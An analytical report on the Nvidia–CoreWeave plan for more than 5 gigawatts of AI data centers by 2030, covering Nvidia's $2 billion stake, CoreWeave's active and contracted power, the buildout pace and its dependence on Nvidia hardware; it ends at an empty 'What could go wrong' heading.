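# CoreWeave's plan for 5 gigawatts of Nvidia-based AI factories by 2030

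## What did Nvidia and CoreWeave announce in January 2026?

On 26 January 2026, Nvidia and CoreWeave announced a plan for CoreWeave to build more than 5 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2030. Nvidia is the dominant maker of AI chips, and CoreWeave rents out computers built around Nvidia's chips. They also announced that Nvidia had bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave stock. The data center plan depended on further agreements that had not yet been signed.

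### CoreWeave's business

CoreWeave was founded in September 2017 and says it began in a New Jersey garage. It opened its cloud platform in 2020. A cloud company runs data centers, which are buildings full of networked computers, and rents out the computers over the internet. In March 2025 CoreWeave listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange, selling 37 million shares at $40 each, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company's financial report for the first quarter of 2026.

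CoreWeave mostly rents out time on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, which requires a vast number of small, similar calculations done at once. AI models need much the same arithmetic, both in training (adjusting the model on large amounts of data) and in inference (running the finished model to answer requests). A GPU therefore handles AI work far faster than a CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. All of CoreWeave's GPUs come from Nvidia because its customers' contracts require them, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*.

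CoreWeave's revenue grew from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024 and $5.1 billion in 2025. Its annual net loss also grew over the same three years, from $594 million to $863 million to $1.2 billion. The company attributes the losses to the cost of expanding.

CoreWeave's customers are AI laboratories, large technology companies and other businesses. Most sign take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for the computing they reserve even if they don't use it. At the end of 2025 these contracts ran for about five years on average. Much of the revenue comes from a few customers. Microsoft alone supplied about 67 percent in 2025, according to an excerpt from CoreWeave's annual filing in *Primary documents*, an online collection of the company's disclosures. Newer contracts reduce this dependence somewhat. Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW,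 Triples Revenue* lists deals from the third quarter of 2025 worth up to $14.2 billion with Meta and $6.5 billion with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer and smaller kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave names the hyperscalers as its main rivals and says that several of them are also its customers. This is an awkward position for a supplier, because a hyperscaler can build its own data centers and will presumably rent only while renting is quicker or cheaper.

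"AI factory" is Nvidia's name for a data center built to train and run AI models. The industry usually measures the size of these sites in electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips they can run. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. It is a rate of energy use, so a site that draws 1 GW for an hour consumes one gigawatt-hour of energy.

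At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had 43 data centers with a little over 850 MW of capacity available to run computers, up from about 70 MW two years earlier. The announced 5 GW is nearly six times the end-of-2025 capacity.

### What the companies said they would do

CoreWeave (2026) posted the joint press release *NVIDIA and CoreWeave Strengthen Collaboration to Accelerate Buildout of AI Factories* on its website. The companies did not say how much CoreWeave would have built by 2030 without the deal, so the release does not show how much the deal adds. They also named no sites and gave no yearly schedule or construction cost. They left unclear whether the 5 GW included capacity CoreWeave already had, but CoreWeave has since described it as additional, for a total of more than 8 GW by 2030.

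Nvidia and CoreWeave listed four things they "intend to" do. The first is to build AI factories that run on Nvidia's computing technology and that CoreWeave develops and operates. Development is the newer role for CoreWeave, which had until then worked almost entirely in buildings leased from other companies. It told investors in its annual report that it was only beginning to develop its own data centers and had limited experience of doing so.

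The companies also intend to use Nvidia's "financial strength" to speed up CoreWeave's procurement of land, power and shell. A shell is the data-center building before the computers are installed, and a powered shell is one with its electricity already connected. Nvidia's backing would help because a landlord or utility that has to spend heavily before the first chip arrives wants assurance that the tenant can pay for many years, and Nvidia is far more creditworthy than CoreWeave, a loss-making company that listed in 2025. The release does not specify whether "financial strength" means a loan, a guarantee, a lease in Nvidia's own name or simply the $2 billion of stock. Nvidia has since made arrangements of this kind for selected customers.

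Nvidia also plans to test two CoreWeave software products. SUNK, short for "Slurm on Kubernetes", lets researchers schedule large training jobs across a cluster of machines. Mission Control monitors the hardware so that operators can repair or replace a failing machine before it delays a customer's work. If the tests go well, the companies will "work toward" including the software in Nvidia's reference architectures, the standard designs it offers to cloud companies and businesses that build with its products. Nvidia did not promise to include it. Inclusion could help CoreWeave earn income without new buildings, by selling the software to operators of other data centers, including its competitors.

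CoreWeave also plans to install several generations of Nvidia products and to adopt new ones early, including the Rubin platform, Vera CPUs and BlueField storage systems. This largely continues its existing practice, since CoreWeave has long marketed itself as having Nvidia's latest chips before other clouds do.

### The share sale and Nvidia's stake

CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives the exact terms of the stock purchase. US-listed companies file this notice with the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), after an important event. Nvidia bought 22,935,780 shares of Class A common stock, which trades on the Nasdaq, at $87.20 each, for a total of $2,000,000,016. The two companies signed the purchase agreement and completed the sale on Friday 23 January, three days before announcing it.

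The investment was a private placement, in which CoreWeave created new shares and sold them directly to Nvidia, so the cash went to CoreWeave and not to existing shareholders. CoreWeave reported receiving $1,985 million after costs in its results for the quarter. The release does not tie the money to a particular use.

Nvidia already held 7 percent of CoreWeave's Class A stock on 31 March 2025, according to a summary of Nvidia's first ownership filing by PortfolioSavvy, a site that tracks such filings. At the end of 2025 it held 24,277,573 shares, according to 13foresight, which takes the figure from Nvidia's quarterly investment reports. That was roughly 6 percent of the about 394 million Class A shares then outstanding. The January purchase nearly doubled Nvidia's holding. NVIDIA's *Schedule 13G/A* (2026), filed on the day of the announcement, reports 47,213,353 shares, exactly the old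 holding plus the new shares, or 11.5 percent of the class.

Nvidia's percentage stake has changed since January, and the sources disagree about its current size. CoreWeave kept issuing stock, and by 30 April 2026 it had 447.6 million Class A shares outstanding. If Nvidia neither bought nor sold shares in the meantime, its stake had fallen to about 10.5 percent. In August, the Fortune article *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) put the stake at close to 13 percent but gave no share count. Based on the April total, 13 percent would be about 58 million shares, some 11 million more than Nvidia reported in January. The filings are the better guide to what Nvidia owned in the first months of the year, and the August figure is best read as approximate.

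Neither percentage gives Nvidia control. CoreWeave also has about 98 million Class B shares, and its share structure concentrates votes among its co-founders. Counting both classes, Nvidia's 47.2 million shares were a little under 9 percent of the company in April. Nvidia certified in its ownership filing that it did not hold the stock to change or influence control of CoreWeave. Nvidia still has influence without those votes because it makes every GPU CoreWeave rents out.

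### What is binding and what is only intended

In its Form 8-K to the regulator, CoreWeave described the share sale in more detail than the buildout. It reported the sale in the past tense and gave a price, a date and the name of a signed contract. It covered the buildout in one sentence under "Other Events", saying that the companies "entered into a collaboration framework" to speed up the construction of more than 5 GW by 2030.

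The filing does not include the terms of that framework. CoreWeave attached only the press release and a routine data file, which don't show whether Nvidia must provide a set amount of help, how long the arrangement lasts, or what happens if CoreWeave builds less than 5 GW. *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*, a notice by CoreWeave's legal adviser Davis Polk, adds no terms either. It too describes what the parties "intend to" do.

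The layout of the Form 8-K is another weak hint that the framework may not be binding. CoreWeave did not report the framework under the form's item for material definitive agreements, which covers important binding contracts outside a company's ordinary business. But it did not list the share purchase agreement there either, and that contract was certainly binding.

The warnings at the end of the filing are stronger evidence. Much of the text is standard language that American companies use to protect themselves from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but one part is specific to this deal. CoreWeave told investors that its statements about the expanded relationship, including the 5 GW, depended on the terms of the framework, on "additional agreements and/or order forms" still to be signed, and on certain conditions. It warned that those agreements "may not be completed" or might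 contain different terms.

CoreWeave's annual report, published after the framework was in place, also stated that the company had no long-term supplier contracts guaranteeing capacity and bought components through individual purchase orders. Companies often repeat such risk warnings from year to year with few changes, so the passage may not have been written with the framework in mind. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the January announcement meant Nvidia had reserved 5 GW worth of chips for CoreWeave. Nvidia's only firm step by 26 January was to buy $2 billion of CoreWeave stock.

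### The companies' reasons and the market's first reaction

Both companies justified the deal by saying that demand for AI was growing exponentially. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the construction under way the "largest infrastructure buildout in human history" and praised how fast CoreWeave builds. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's co-founder and chief executive, argued that AI works best when the same partners design the software, infrastructure and operations together. He also said that Blackwell, Nvidia's chip generation at the time, offered the lowest cost for inference. According to the release, the $2 billion reflected Nvidia's confidence in CoreWeave's business, team and strategy.

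These statements come from a seller and its customer, and the release contains no figures to back them. CoreWeave's accounts offer some support. Its revenue backlog, the revenue that customers have committed to under signed contracts but that CoreWeave has not yet earned, grew from about $15 billion to $66.8 billion during 2025. That growth shows real demand for the capacity those contracts cover, but it doesn't establish whether there is demand for another 5 GW.

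Nvidia had its own commercial reason to invest, because CoreWeave fills its data centers with Nvidia chips. Critics of the AI boom object to this kind of loop, in which a chipmaker invests in a company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. Sales then look stronger than they would if customers had to raise all the money elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, called the investment the latest of the "circular financing deals" that had raised the valuations of AI companies and added to worries about a bubble.

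The objection describes the deal fairly, but the sum is small compared with CoreWeave's spending. In the first three months of 2026, the company paid $7.7 billion for property and equipment. Nvidia's $2 billion would cover less than four weeks at that rate, so it could not have financed much of CoreWeave's chip buying and could not fund much of the 5 GW buildout. If Nvidia's backing makes a large difference to the plan, it will be through Nvidia's credit or the confidence it gives other lenders and investors.

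CoreWeave's shares initially rose on the news, gaining about 9 percent before the market opened that Monday, as cryptonewz (2026) reported. According to Fintool, a financial research service, they reached $95.98 during the day, up roughly 10 percent, while Nvidia's shares gained 1.5 percent.

Huang resigned unexpectedly in November 2026, and the German market report *CoreWeave-Aktie* (2026) singled out CoreWeave as especially exposed to the change. Colette Kress, Nvidia's longtime finance chief and now its interim chief executive, promised that support for neoclouds would stay "disciplined and selective", according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's stock pops* (2026). By then, CoreWeave's stock had lost more than half its value in three months. It traded at $57.44 on 12 November, even after a 13 percent jump that morning, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Climbs 13% as AI Infrastructure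 Names Rally Together* (2026). At that price, the shares Nvidia had bought in January for $2 billion were worth about $1.3 billion.

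## What does the 5-gigawatt target count, and how far along is CoreWeave?

CoreWeave now counts the 5 GW in the January announcement on top of the power it had already contracted, so its goal is at least 8 GW by 2030. At the end of September 2026, it had a little over 1.7 GW available to run computers.

### From 5 gigawatts to 8

CoreWeave measures its size in two ways. Active power is the electrical capacity at its sites that is already available to run computing. Contracted power is all the capacity it has secured by contract, whether or not it is active yet. At the end of 2025, a few weeks before the announcement, CoreWeave had about 3.1 GW of contracted power, of which 0.85 GW was active.

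Someone who read only the January press release could reasonably take "more than 5 GW" as CoreWeave's planned total for 2030. On that reading, the plan was fairly modest, because CoreWeave had already signed contracts for about 60 percent of it and needed only another 1.9 GW.

A month later, on CoreWeave's *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, chief executive Michael Intrator described the objective differently, as adding more than 5 GW "beyond our already contracted footprint by 2030". With the 3.1 GW already under contract, that would total just over 8 GW. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the plan the same way.

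Intrator later began to state the total himself. On CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), in May, he said the company was well placed to reach "more than 8 gigawatts of active power by 2030". In August, on CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the goal was "at least 8 gigawatts by 2030". The two wordings probably describe the same goal, since the figures are round.

CoreWeave has kept its goal at 8 GW while signing new contracts, so those contracts count toward the additional 5 GW. By the end of September 2026, its contracted power had grown from 3.1 GW to over 4.6 GW, so it had secured about 1.5 GW, or 30 percent, of the additional 5 GW. Little or none of that 1.5 GW is likely to be running yet, because CoreWeave is still waiting for much of the 3.1 GW it had contracted earlier.

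Intrator's May statement is the best evidence that the 8 GW means active power, because it is the only time he named the measure and he has not withdrawn it. The February wording, "additional data center capacity", could also have described 8 GW under contract, much of it still unbuilt. In August he gave the 8 GW goal twice without naming the measure, first directly after the figure for active power and later after a passage about contracts and land. A goal of 8 GW of active power is harder to meet than one of 8 GW under contract, since CoreWeave's sites have taken a year and a half or more to go from contract to active power.

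CoreWeave has not specified whether "by 2030" means before 2030 begins or before it ends, a difference of one year in a plan with about four years left. Its executives are usually more precise about nearer goals, using phrases such as "by the end of 2026" or "as we exit 2027".

It is also not entirely clear how Nvidia's 5 GW fits into the 8 GW. Morgan Stanley analyst Keith Weiss asked Intrator about this in May. Intrator did not say how much of the total depends on Nvidia. He replied that CoreWeave had secured 2 GW in the previous twelve months and could secure sites at very large scale without help from Nvidia or anyone else. He said the 5 GW let CoreWeave go faster "on an opportunistic basis". His answer makes the January figure sound more like an option to call on Nvidia's help than 5 GW that the two companies have set aside. The 8 GW is CoreWeave's own target, which it could reach with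 a lot of help from Nvidia or very little.

### What the two measures leave out

Contracted power comes from CoreWeave's agreements with its suppliers, mostly the companies that own the data centers it leases. The computing that customers have agreed to buy is a separate figure, which CoreWeave reports in dollars as its revenue backlog. On the May call, Nehal Chokshi, an analyst at the investment bank Northland, estimated that customers' orders would use about 2 GW of the roughly 3.4 GW he counted as contracted, leaving about 1.4 GW for CoreWeave to assign to customers. Intrator did not dispute the estimate, and agreed that "allocate" was probably a better word than "sell" because demand was so strong.

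Contracted power also leaves out sites that CoreWeave has only partly secured. In August the company had more than 1.5 GW of "further potential power" beyond its contracts. This consisted of land with access to electricity, options to expand at existing sites, and letters of intent, which are preliminary and usually non-binding agreements. With the 4.2 GW then under contract, the total was about 5.7 GW, and CoreWeave had not disclosed sources for the remaining more than 2 GW of its 8 GW goal.

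Active power is a firmer measure, but it includes a little capacity where the computers aren't working yet. Once CoreWeave receives a powered shell, it needs one to two months on average to install and test the equipment, according to Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's chief financial officer. It typically earns revenue from the new space by the third month.

Figures for June 2026 suggest that CoreWeave counts power as active before it finishes this work. It added more than 300 MW of active power that month. Agrawal told investors that much of the quarter's power had arrived "very late" and that CoreWeave would put a large amount of equipment into service early in the next quarter. The value of equipment and construction not yet in service rose from $9.6 billion to $11.9 billion over the quarter. So the 1.5 GW that CoreWeave reported for the end of June probably included some halls where the computers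 were not yet working for customers. The delay is only a month or two, so it matters little for a goal several years away, but it can considerably affect comparisons between a quarter's power and its revenue.

CoreWeave's results releases and earnings calls give both measures without specifying whether they cover only the computers or the whole site. A data center also uses electricity for cooling and lighting, and loses some in its power equipment. If these took a quarter as much electricity as the computers, a site with 8 GW of computers would need 10 GW from the grid. Without knowing which definition CoreWeave uses, nobody can convert the 8 GW goal directly into electricity demand or compare it precisely with another company's figure. CoreWeave's own quarters can still be compared with each other, provided it has counted the same way throughout.

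### Progress so far

CoreWeave's active power grew from just over 10 MW at the end of 2022 to 360 MW at the end of 2024, according to its one-page second-quarter summary, *2Q26 Results* (2026). The table below gives the more recent quarters. Its last column, contracted minus active power, is approximate because CoreWeave rounds its figures and often reports them as "more than" a given amount.

| Date | Active power (GW) | Contracted power (GW) | Contracted but not yet active (GW) |
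|---|---|---|---|
| End of September 2025 | 0.59 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| End of December 2025 | over 0.85 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| End of March 2026 | over 1 | over 3.5 | 2.5 |
| End of June 2026 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| End of September 2026 | over 1.7 | over 4.6 | 2.9 |
| End of December 2026 (expected) | over 1.85 | no forecast | – |

The first row comes from CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). For the next three quarters, the figures in CoreWeave's results releases match those its executives gave on the calls. The year-end release reports about 260 MW of new active power in the fourth quarter of 2025, and the release for the first quarter of 2026 reports that active power passed 1 GW. The second-quarter release, CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand*, reports an increase of nearly 500 MW, the largest quarterly increase to that point.

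CoreWeave's measured progress depends heavily on the target and on whether one counts active or contracted power. Its active power in September 2026 was about 34 percent of 5 GW and 21 percent of 8 GW. Its contracted power was 92 percent of 5 GW and a little under 58 percent of 8 GW. The lowest figure, 21 percent, is the right one for the goal as Intrator stated it in May.

CoreWeave's sites will also have to get much larger. The company had 51 active data centers in mid-2026, averaging about 29 MW each. At that size, 8 GW would take more than 270 data centers. Newer projects are already far bigger. One contract for capacity in Indonesia covers 360 MW, as much as the whole company had running at the end of 2024.

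### Why contracts grow faster than active power

Between the end of June and the end of September 2026, CoreWeave's contracted power grew by about 900 MW and its active power by about 200 MW. The difference is mostly due to timing. When CoreWeave signs a lease, it immediately adds the full amount to its contracted power, even if the landlord has not started building. It can add that power to the active total only as the landlord or utility delivers electricity to the site, often one part at a time.

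The timing of a few large deals can make one quarter look very different from the next. CoreWeave signed contracts for roughly 500 MW in the first six weeks of the July to September quarter, more than half of the quarter's total. Active power also grows unevenly. CoreWeave activated 300 MW in June, more than it had added in any previous full quarter. A delay into July would have shifted some of that growth to the third quarter. Across the second and third quarters, active power grew by an average of about 350 MW a quarter and contracted power by about 550 MW.

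Judging by CoreWeave's own figures, contracted power usually takes roughly eighteen months to two years to become active. The company had 1.3 GW in its portfolio at the end of 2024, and its active power passed that level in June 2026, almost eighteen months later. In February 2026 it expected virtually all of the 3.1 GW it had contracted by the end of 2025 to come online by the end of 2027, a delay of up to two years. CoreWeave disclosed its Indonesia contract in August 2026 and expects the first power from it about eighteen months later, in early 2028. These are rough comparisons of totals, and some individual sites will have taken much longer.

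Very little of this delay comes from installing computers, which takes CoreWeave one to two months. Most of it comes before CoreWeave receives the building, while others put up the shell and connect the electricity, and delays at that stage are largely outside its control. Intrator told analysts in May that labor, memory and storage were limits in addition to power.

CoreWeave's guidance for 2026, its official forecast to investors, shows that it expects a large gap to remain between its contracted and active power. It began the year by forecasting more than 1.7 GW of active power by the end of December, and raised this to more than 1.85 GW in August. By the end of September, it had already met the original forecast. If it ends the year at 1.85 GW and signs nothing more, about 2.75 GW of its contracted power will still be inactive, up from 2.2 GW a year earlier, because it has signed contracts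 for new power faster than it has activated it. But CoreWeave is activating power faster than before, and the active share of its contracted power will have risen from 27 to 40 percent.

This is a reasonable position for a company with a 2030 target, since it has to secure power before it can activate it. But the contracted figure is a poor guide to what CoreWeave can sell today. The 4.6 GW is contracted power, while the 5 GW in the January announcement refers to active power, so comparing them doesn't show that CoreWeave is close to its target.

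### The pace needed to reach 2030

If CoreWeave ends 2026 with 1.85 GW of active power, it would need another 3.15 GW to reach 5 GW and 6.15 GW to reach 8 GW. It would have four years to add that power if the deadline is the end of 2030, or three if it is the start.

| Goal for active power | Needed each year, deadline at end of 2030 | Needed each year, deadline at start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 0.8 GW | 1.05 GW |
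| 8 GW | 1.5 GW | 2.05 GW |

CoreWeave should add about 1 GW in 2026, roughly double the 0.49 GW it added in 2025. If it kept to the 2026 pace, it would have about 5.85 GW at the end of 2030, which is above 5 GW but more than a quarter short of 8 GW. Even with a deadline at the start of 2030, that pace would bring it very close to 5 GW. CoreWeave can therefore roughly keep its 2026 pace if the target means 5 GW, but would have to speed up by half, and perhaps double its pace, if it means 8 GW.

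To reach 8 GW by the end of 2030, CoreWeave would have to add an average of about 385 MW a quarter for sixteen quarters. It exceeded that rate in only one of the five quarters from July 2025 to September 2026, when it added nearly 500 MW between April and June 2026. If the deadline is the start of 2030, the required average rises to about 510 MW, slightly more than CoreWeave added in its best quarter so far.

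CoreWeave's year-end forecast implies about 350 MW of new active power in the second half of 2026, down from about 650 MW in the first half and also well below the pace the company needs. But the forecast is a minimum, and CoreWeave has already beaten its previous one, so it may well add more.

The task looks easier in percentage terms. CoreWeave's active power more than doubled in 2025 and will have more than doubled again in 2026. To reach 8 GW by the end of 2030, it needs to grow by about 44 percent a year, or about 63 percent a year to meet the earlier deadline. Intrator favors this measure and has argued that each new site becomes easier to absorb as the company grows. He has a point about profit margins, since the cost of opening a site reduces a larger company's margins less. The argument is less convincing for construction, because a 500 MW site needs the same transformers, electricians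 and grid connection whether its tenant already runs 1 GW or 5 GW.

CoreWeave's forecasts for 2027 imply that it expects to speed up. If virtually all of the 3.1 GW it had contracted by the end of 2025 is running by the end of 2027, it will have added about 1.25 GW in 2027. Its revenue forecasts point to a similar figure. In August the company expected to end 2026 with revenue running at $18.5 billion to $19.5 billion a year, or a little over $10 billion for each gigawatt of active power. It had earlier forecast more than $30 billion a year by the end of 2027, which would take about 3 GW at the same rate. This estimate is rough because CoreWeave has raised its prices and sells services that need few extra chips.

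If CoreWeave has 3.1 GW at the end of 2027, it would need to add about 1.6 GW a year to reach 8 GW by the end of 2030, which is demanding but continues the present trend. To reach 8 GW by the start of 2030, it would need to add about 2.45 GW a year, nearly two and a half times what it expects to add in 2026. CoreWeave would have to roughly double its pace in 2028 and maintain that pace in 2029.

CoreWeave also still needed to sign contracts for about 3.4 GW at the end of September 2026. If sites take two years to go from contract to active power, it must have all 8 GW under contract by the end of 2028 to meet the later deadline. That means signing about 1.5 GW a year, which is slower than it managed in 2025 or in the first nine months of 2026. To meet the earlier deadline, it would have to sign all 3.4 GW by the end of 2027, or about 2.7 GW a year, a rate it has not yet achieved over a full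 year.

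## Will the sites run only Nvidia hardware?

Nearly all the AI chips at CoreWeave's new sites will probably come from Nvidia, but the two companies have not publicly promised this. In their January release, they said only that they intended to build AI factories with Nvidia's computing platform and to install several generations of its products. They did not rule out other suppliers, although the 5 GW is often described as running exclusively on Nvidia hardware. CoreWeave left the terms of their collaboration framework out of its notice to the regulator, so the framework could still contain an exclusivity clause.

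The January statement also covers only the AI factories in the joint plan. CoreWeave could meet part of its 8 GW goal with sites it secures without Nvidia's help, and the two companies did not say which chips those sites would use.

### Why CoreWeave offers only Nvidia GPUs

The clearest restriction is that CoreWeave's contracts with its customers require Nvidia GPUs, so it can't move those customers to cheaper chips on its own, whatever it has agreed with Nvidia. But its annual filing, quoted in *Primary documents*, refers only to "current customer contracts", so a new customer could presumably order something else.

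The main alternatives are custom AI chips, or ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), which companies design for a narrower range of calculations than a GPU handles. Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is the best known. On CoreWeave's February 2026 earnings call, JPMorgan analyst Mark Murphy asked Intrator whether he was inclined to work with custom chips, which Murphy thought offered better value for inference. Intrator replied that customers come to CoreWeave because it runs Nvidia's technology so well, and that the company was "unable to catch up" with demand for it. He accepted that customers might want other suppliers' chips too. He didn't dispute Murphy's point about value or mention any agreement that would stop CoreWeave from offering custom chips.

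Nick Robbins, CoreWeave's vice president of corporate development, also gave a commercial reason later that year, in The Information's *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say ‘No’ to TPUs Amid Google’s Push*. He said CoreWeave puts each dollar and megawatt where it expects the highest return for the longest time. He argued that if 99 percent of the market wants one product, it makes sense to concentrate on it, even if its share might fall to 90 percent.

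An executive at Nebius, a rival neocloud, also gave the 99 percent figure, for the demand his own company sees. The figure doesn't measure the whole market, and neoclouds probably underestimate demand for TPUs because customers who want them have little reason to ask a company that doesn't offer them. Robbins's better argument was that the largest TPU users, Google, Anthropic and Meta, are also among the largest buyers of GPUs, so a customer that adopts TPUs doesn't necessarily stop renting from CoreWeave.

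Google talked to CoreWeave in 2025 about hosting TPUs alongside its GPUs, but The Information reported that these talks and similar ones with the neocloud Crusoe made little progress. The talks suggest that no agreement with Nvidia barred CoreWeave from using TPUs at the time, but they took place before the January framework, so they don't show what CoreWeave agreed to in it. CoreWeave does not appear to have used AI chips from any company other than Nvidia in 2026.

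Even a site where every GPU is Nvidia's would include hardware from other companies. Dell, for example, supplied some of CoreWeave's racks. Buyers of Nvidia's GPUs can also choose another company's CPUs. Roach (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* that Oracle's cloud would add clusters that connect Nvidia's newest GPUs to servers with Intel processors.

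### The Nvidia products CoreWeave has running

CoreWeave runs several generations of Nvidia GPUs. In February 2026 it was still signing new contracts for the A100 and H100, older models that customers now use largely for inference. Most of its recent growth has come from Blackwell systems, including the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia CPUs. CoreWeave also made the HGX B300, another Blackwell system, generally available, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave launches latest Nvidia instances, adds Weights & Biases tools*.

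Rubin is the GPU generation after Blackwell. CoreWeave installs it as the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that works as one large computer. Each rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave details rack scale engineering for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Nvidia's NVLink connects all 72 GPUs so they can share the work of a model too large for any one of them. Separate Nvidia networks link the racks to each other. A cloud company that buys the rack therefore relies on Nvidia for CPUs and networking as well as GPUs.

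On 1 June 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced that it was the first AI cloud provider with a fully tested and working Vera Rubin NVL72. *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Cognition, which makes the AI software engineer Devin, became the first customer to use a cluster of these racks in early September. CoreWeave therefore met its plan to offer Rubin in the second half of 2026, but it has not said how many Rubin racks it is running.

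Cognition reported that the new racks processed up to 4.8 times as many tokens as GB200 racks when running inference for SWE-2. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Nvidia reported ten times the throughput per megawatt of the GB200's generation, based on a CoreWeave test with the DeepSeek-R1 model. The two tests used different models, and only Nvidia's figure adjusts for power. Cognition's result is probably closer to what a customer can expect, but it is also a best case.

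Vera CPUs can also be used outside the Rubin rack, in servers without GPUs. AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, create a lot of work for CPUs. A GPU runs the model that selects each step, and a CPU carries out that step by running a program, searching a database or calling an outside service. If the CPUs are slow, expensive GPUs sit idle. CoreWeave's standalone Vera servers were still planned in early October, according to Gayton (2026) in *Nvidia and CoreWeave rethink agentic AI infrastructure*. Oracle made its own generally available on 28 October, Roach reported.

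BlueField is Nvidia's line of processors for data traffic and storage. Nvidia designed the newest storage systems in the line, BlueField-4 STX, partly to hold a model's key-value cache, which contains the results of calculations on text the model has already read. Keeping the cache means the GPUs don't have to repeat those calculations each time a long conversation continues. The system can skip some of the usual protection against data loss because a lost cache is fairly easy to rebuild (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

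In March, NVIDIA (2026) named CoreWeave as an early adopter of these storage systems and said it expected its partners to begin shipping them in the second half of the year. There is no clear public evidence that CoreWeave had any running by early December. Of the three new products named in the January release, Rubin, whose racks include Vera CPUs, is the only one that CoreWeave's customers are known to be using.

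### How many GPUs 5 gigawatts could hold

A data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. The number of racks a site can run is its total power divided by its PUE, then divided by the power of one rack.

If the PUE is 1.2 and a Vera Rubin rack draws 200 kilowatts (kW), the computers would get about 4.17 GW of the 5 GW, enough for about 20,800 racks, or 1.5 million GPUs. The PUE and rack power are round assumptions that do not come from CoreWeave.

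This estimate is somewhat too high, because storage, standalone CPUs and the networks between racks also need power. If they used 10 percent of the computers' share, 3.75 GW would remain for 18,750 GPU racks, or 1.35 million GPUs. The result depends heavily on how much power each rack uses, as the table shows. It also depends on whether CoreWeave's 5 GW covers the whole site or only the computers, which the company has not specified.

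| Assumptions for 5 GW | GPU racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| PUE 1.2, 200 kW a rack, nothing for other equipment | 20,800 | 1.5 million |
| Same, with 10 percent of computer power for other equipment | 18,750 | 1.35 million |
| Same, but 250 kW a rack | 15,000 | 1.1 million |
| 200 kW a rack and 10 percent for other equipment, but 5 GW covers only the computers | 22,500 | 1.6 million |
| CoreWeave's own ratio from late 2025 | – | 1.9 million |

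The last row uses figures from CoreWeave's February call. Intrator said that bringing more than 260 MW online in the fourth quarter of 2025 involved more than 100,000 GPUs. That is roughly 2.6 kW per GPU, including its share of networking, storage and anything else CoreWeave counts in active power. At that rate, 5 GW would power about 1.9 million GPUs.

This is the only estimate in the table based on real sites, but it is rough. Both of Intrator's figures are minimums, and CoreWeave may count power as active before it has installed all the GPUs. The ratio also comes from a quarter before Rubin was available. With 200 kW racks and the 10 percent allowance, each Rubin GPU would take about 3.7 kW of the site's power, so the same site would hold fewer GPUs.

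A reasonable range for the 5 GW is therefore 1 to 2 million GPUs. The final number could fall below that, because many of the sites will open in 2028 or later and may use chips that draw more power than Rubin. Fewer GPUs could still do as much computing. If Nvidia's tenfold figure held for even some of a site's work, a megawatt of Rubin GPUs would do far more of that work than a megawatt of the previous generation.

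### What CoreWeave gains from relying on Nvidia

CoreWeave's close relationship with Nvidia, which is also a large shareholder, helps it get new chips early, but the advantage may not last long. Mitchell (2026) reported in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* that Nvidia's newest racks were also running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle by 22 July, seven weeks after CoreWeave announced its first working Vera Rubin rack. A lead of a few weeks can help CoreWeave win a customer that wants the newest chips immediately, but it matters less to a customer signing a five-year contract.

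Using one supplier also makes the data centers easier to run. CoreWeave's customers can manage Rubin racks with the same tools they use for the GB200 and GB300, Patrizio reported. Chen Goldberg, who leads product and engineering at CoreWeave, said the aim was for customers to start using a new type of rack within days. TPUs would require different software, spare parts and expertise, and CoreWeave would have to pay for these before knowing how many customers wanted TPUs.

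*CoreWeave's next test* (Vellante, 2026) drew on 13 interviews with customers and companies that had considered CoreWeave. It found that buyers came to CoreWeave because GPUs were scarce, but that performance, cost and the experience of using the service gave them reasons to stay. The sample is small, and some of the companies that tried CoreWeave did not become customers. Still, the interviews suggest that CoreWeave would keep some of its appeal if Nvidia's chips became easier to get elsewhere.

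Lenders are also more familiar with Nvidia's GPUs. CoreWeave borrows heavily against its chips and customer contracts, so its lenders need to know that another company would rent or buy the chips if a customer failed to pay. The market for TPUs outside Google is much smaller. When the neocloud Fluidstack agreed to supply TPUs to Anthropic, Google guaranteed billions of dollars in related leases and debt, according to The Information. CoreWeave would probably need similar help to finance TPUs on a large scale.

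### What could go wrong

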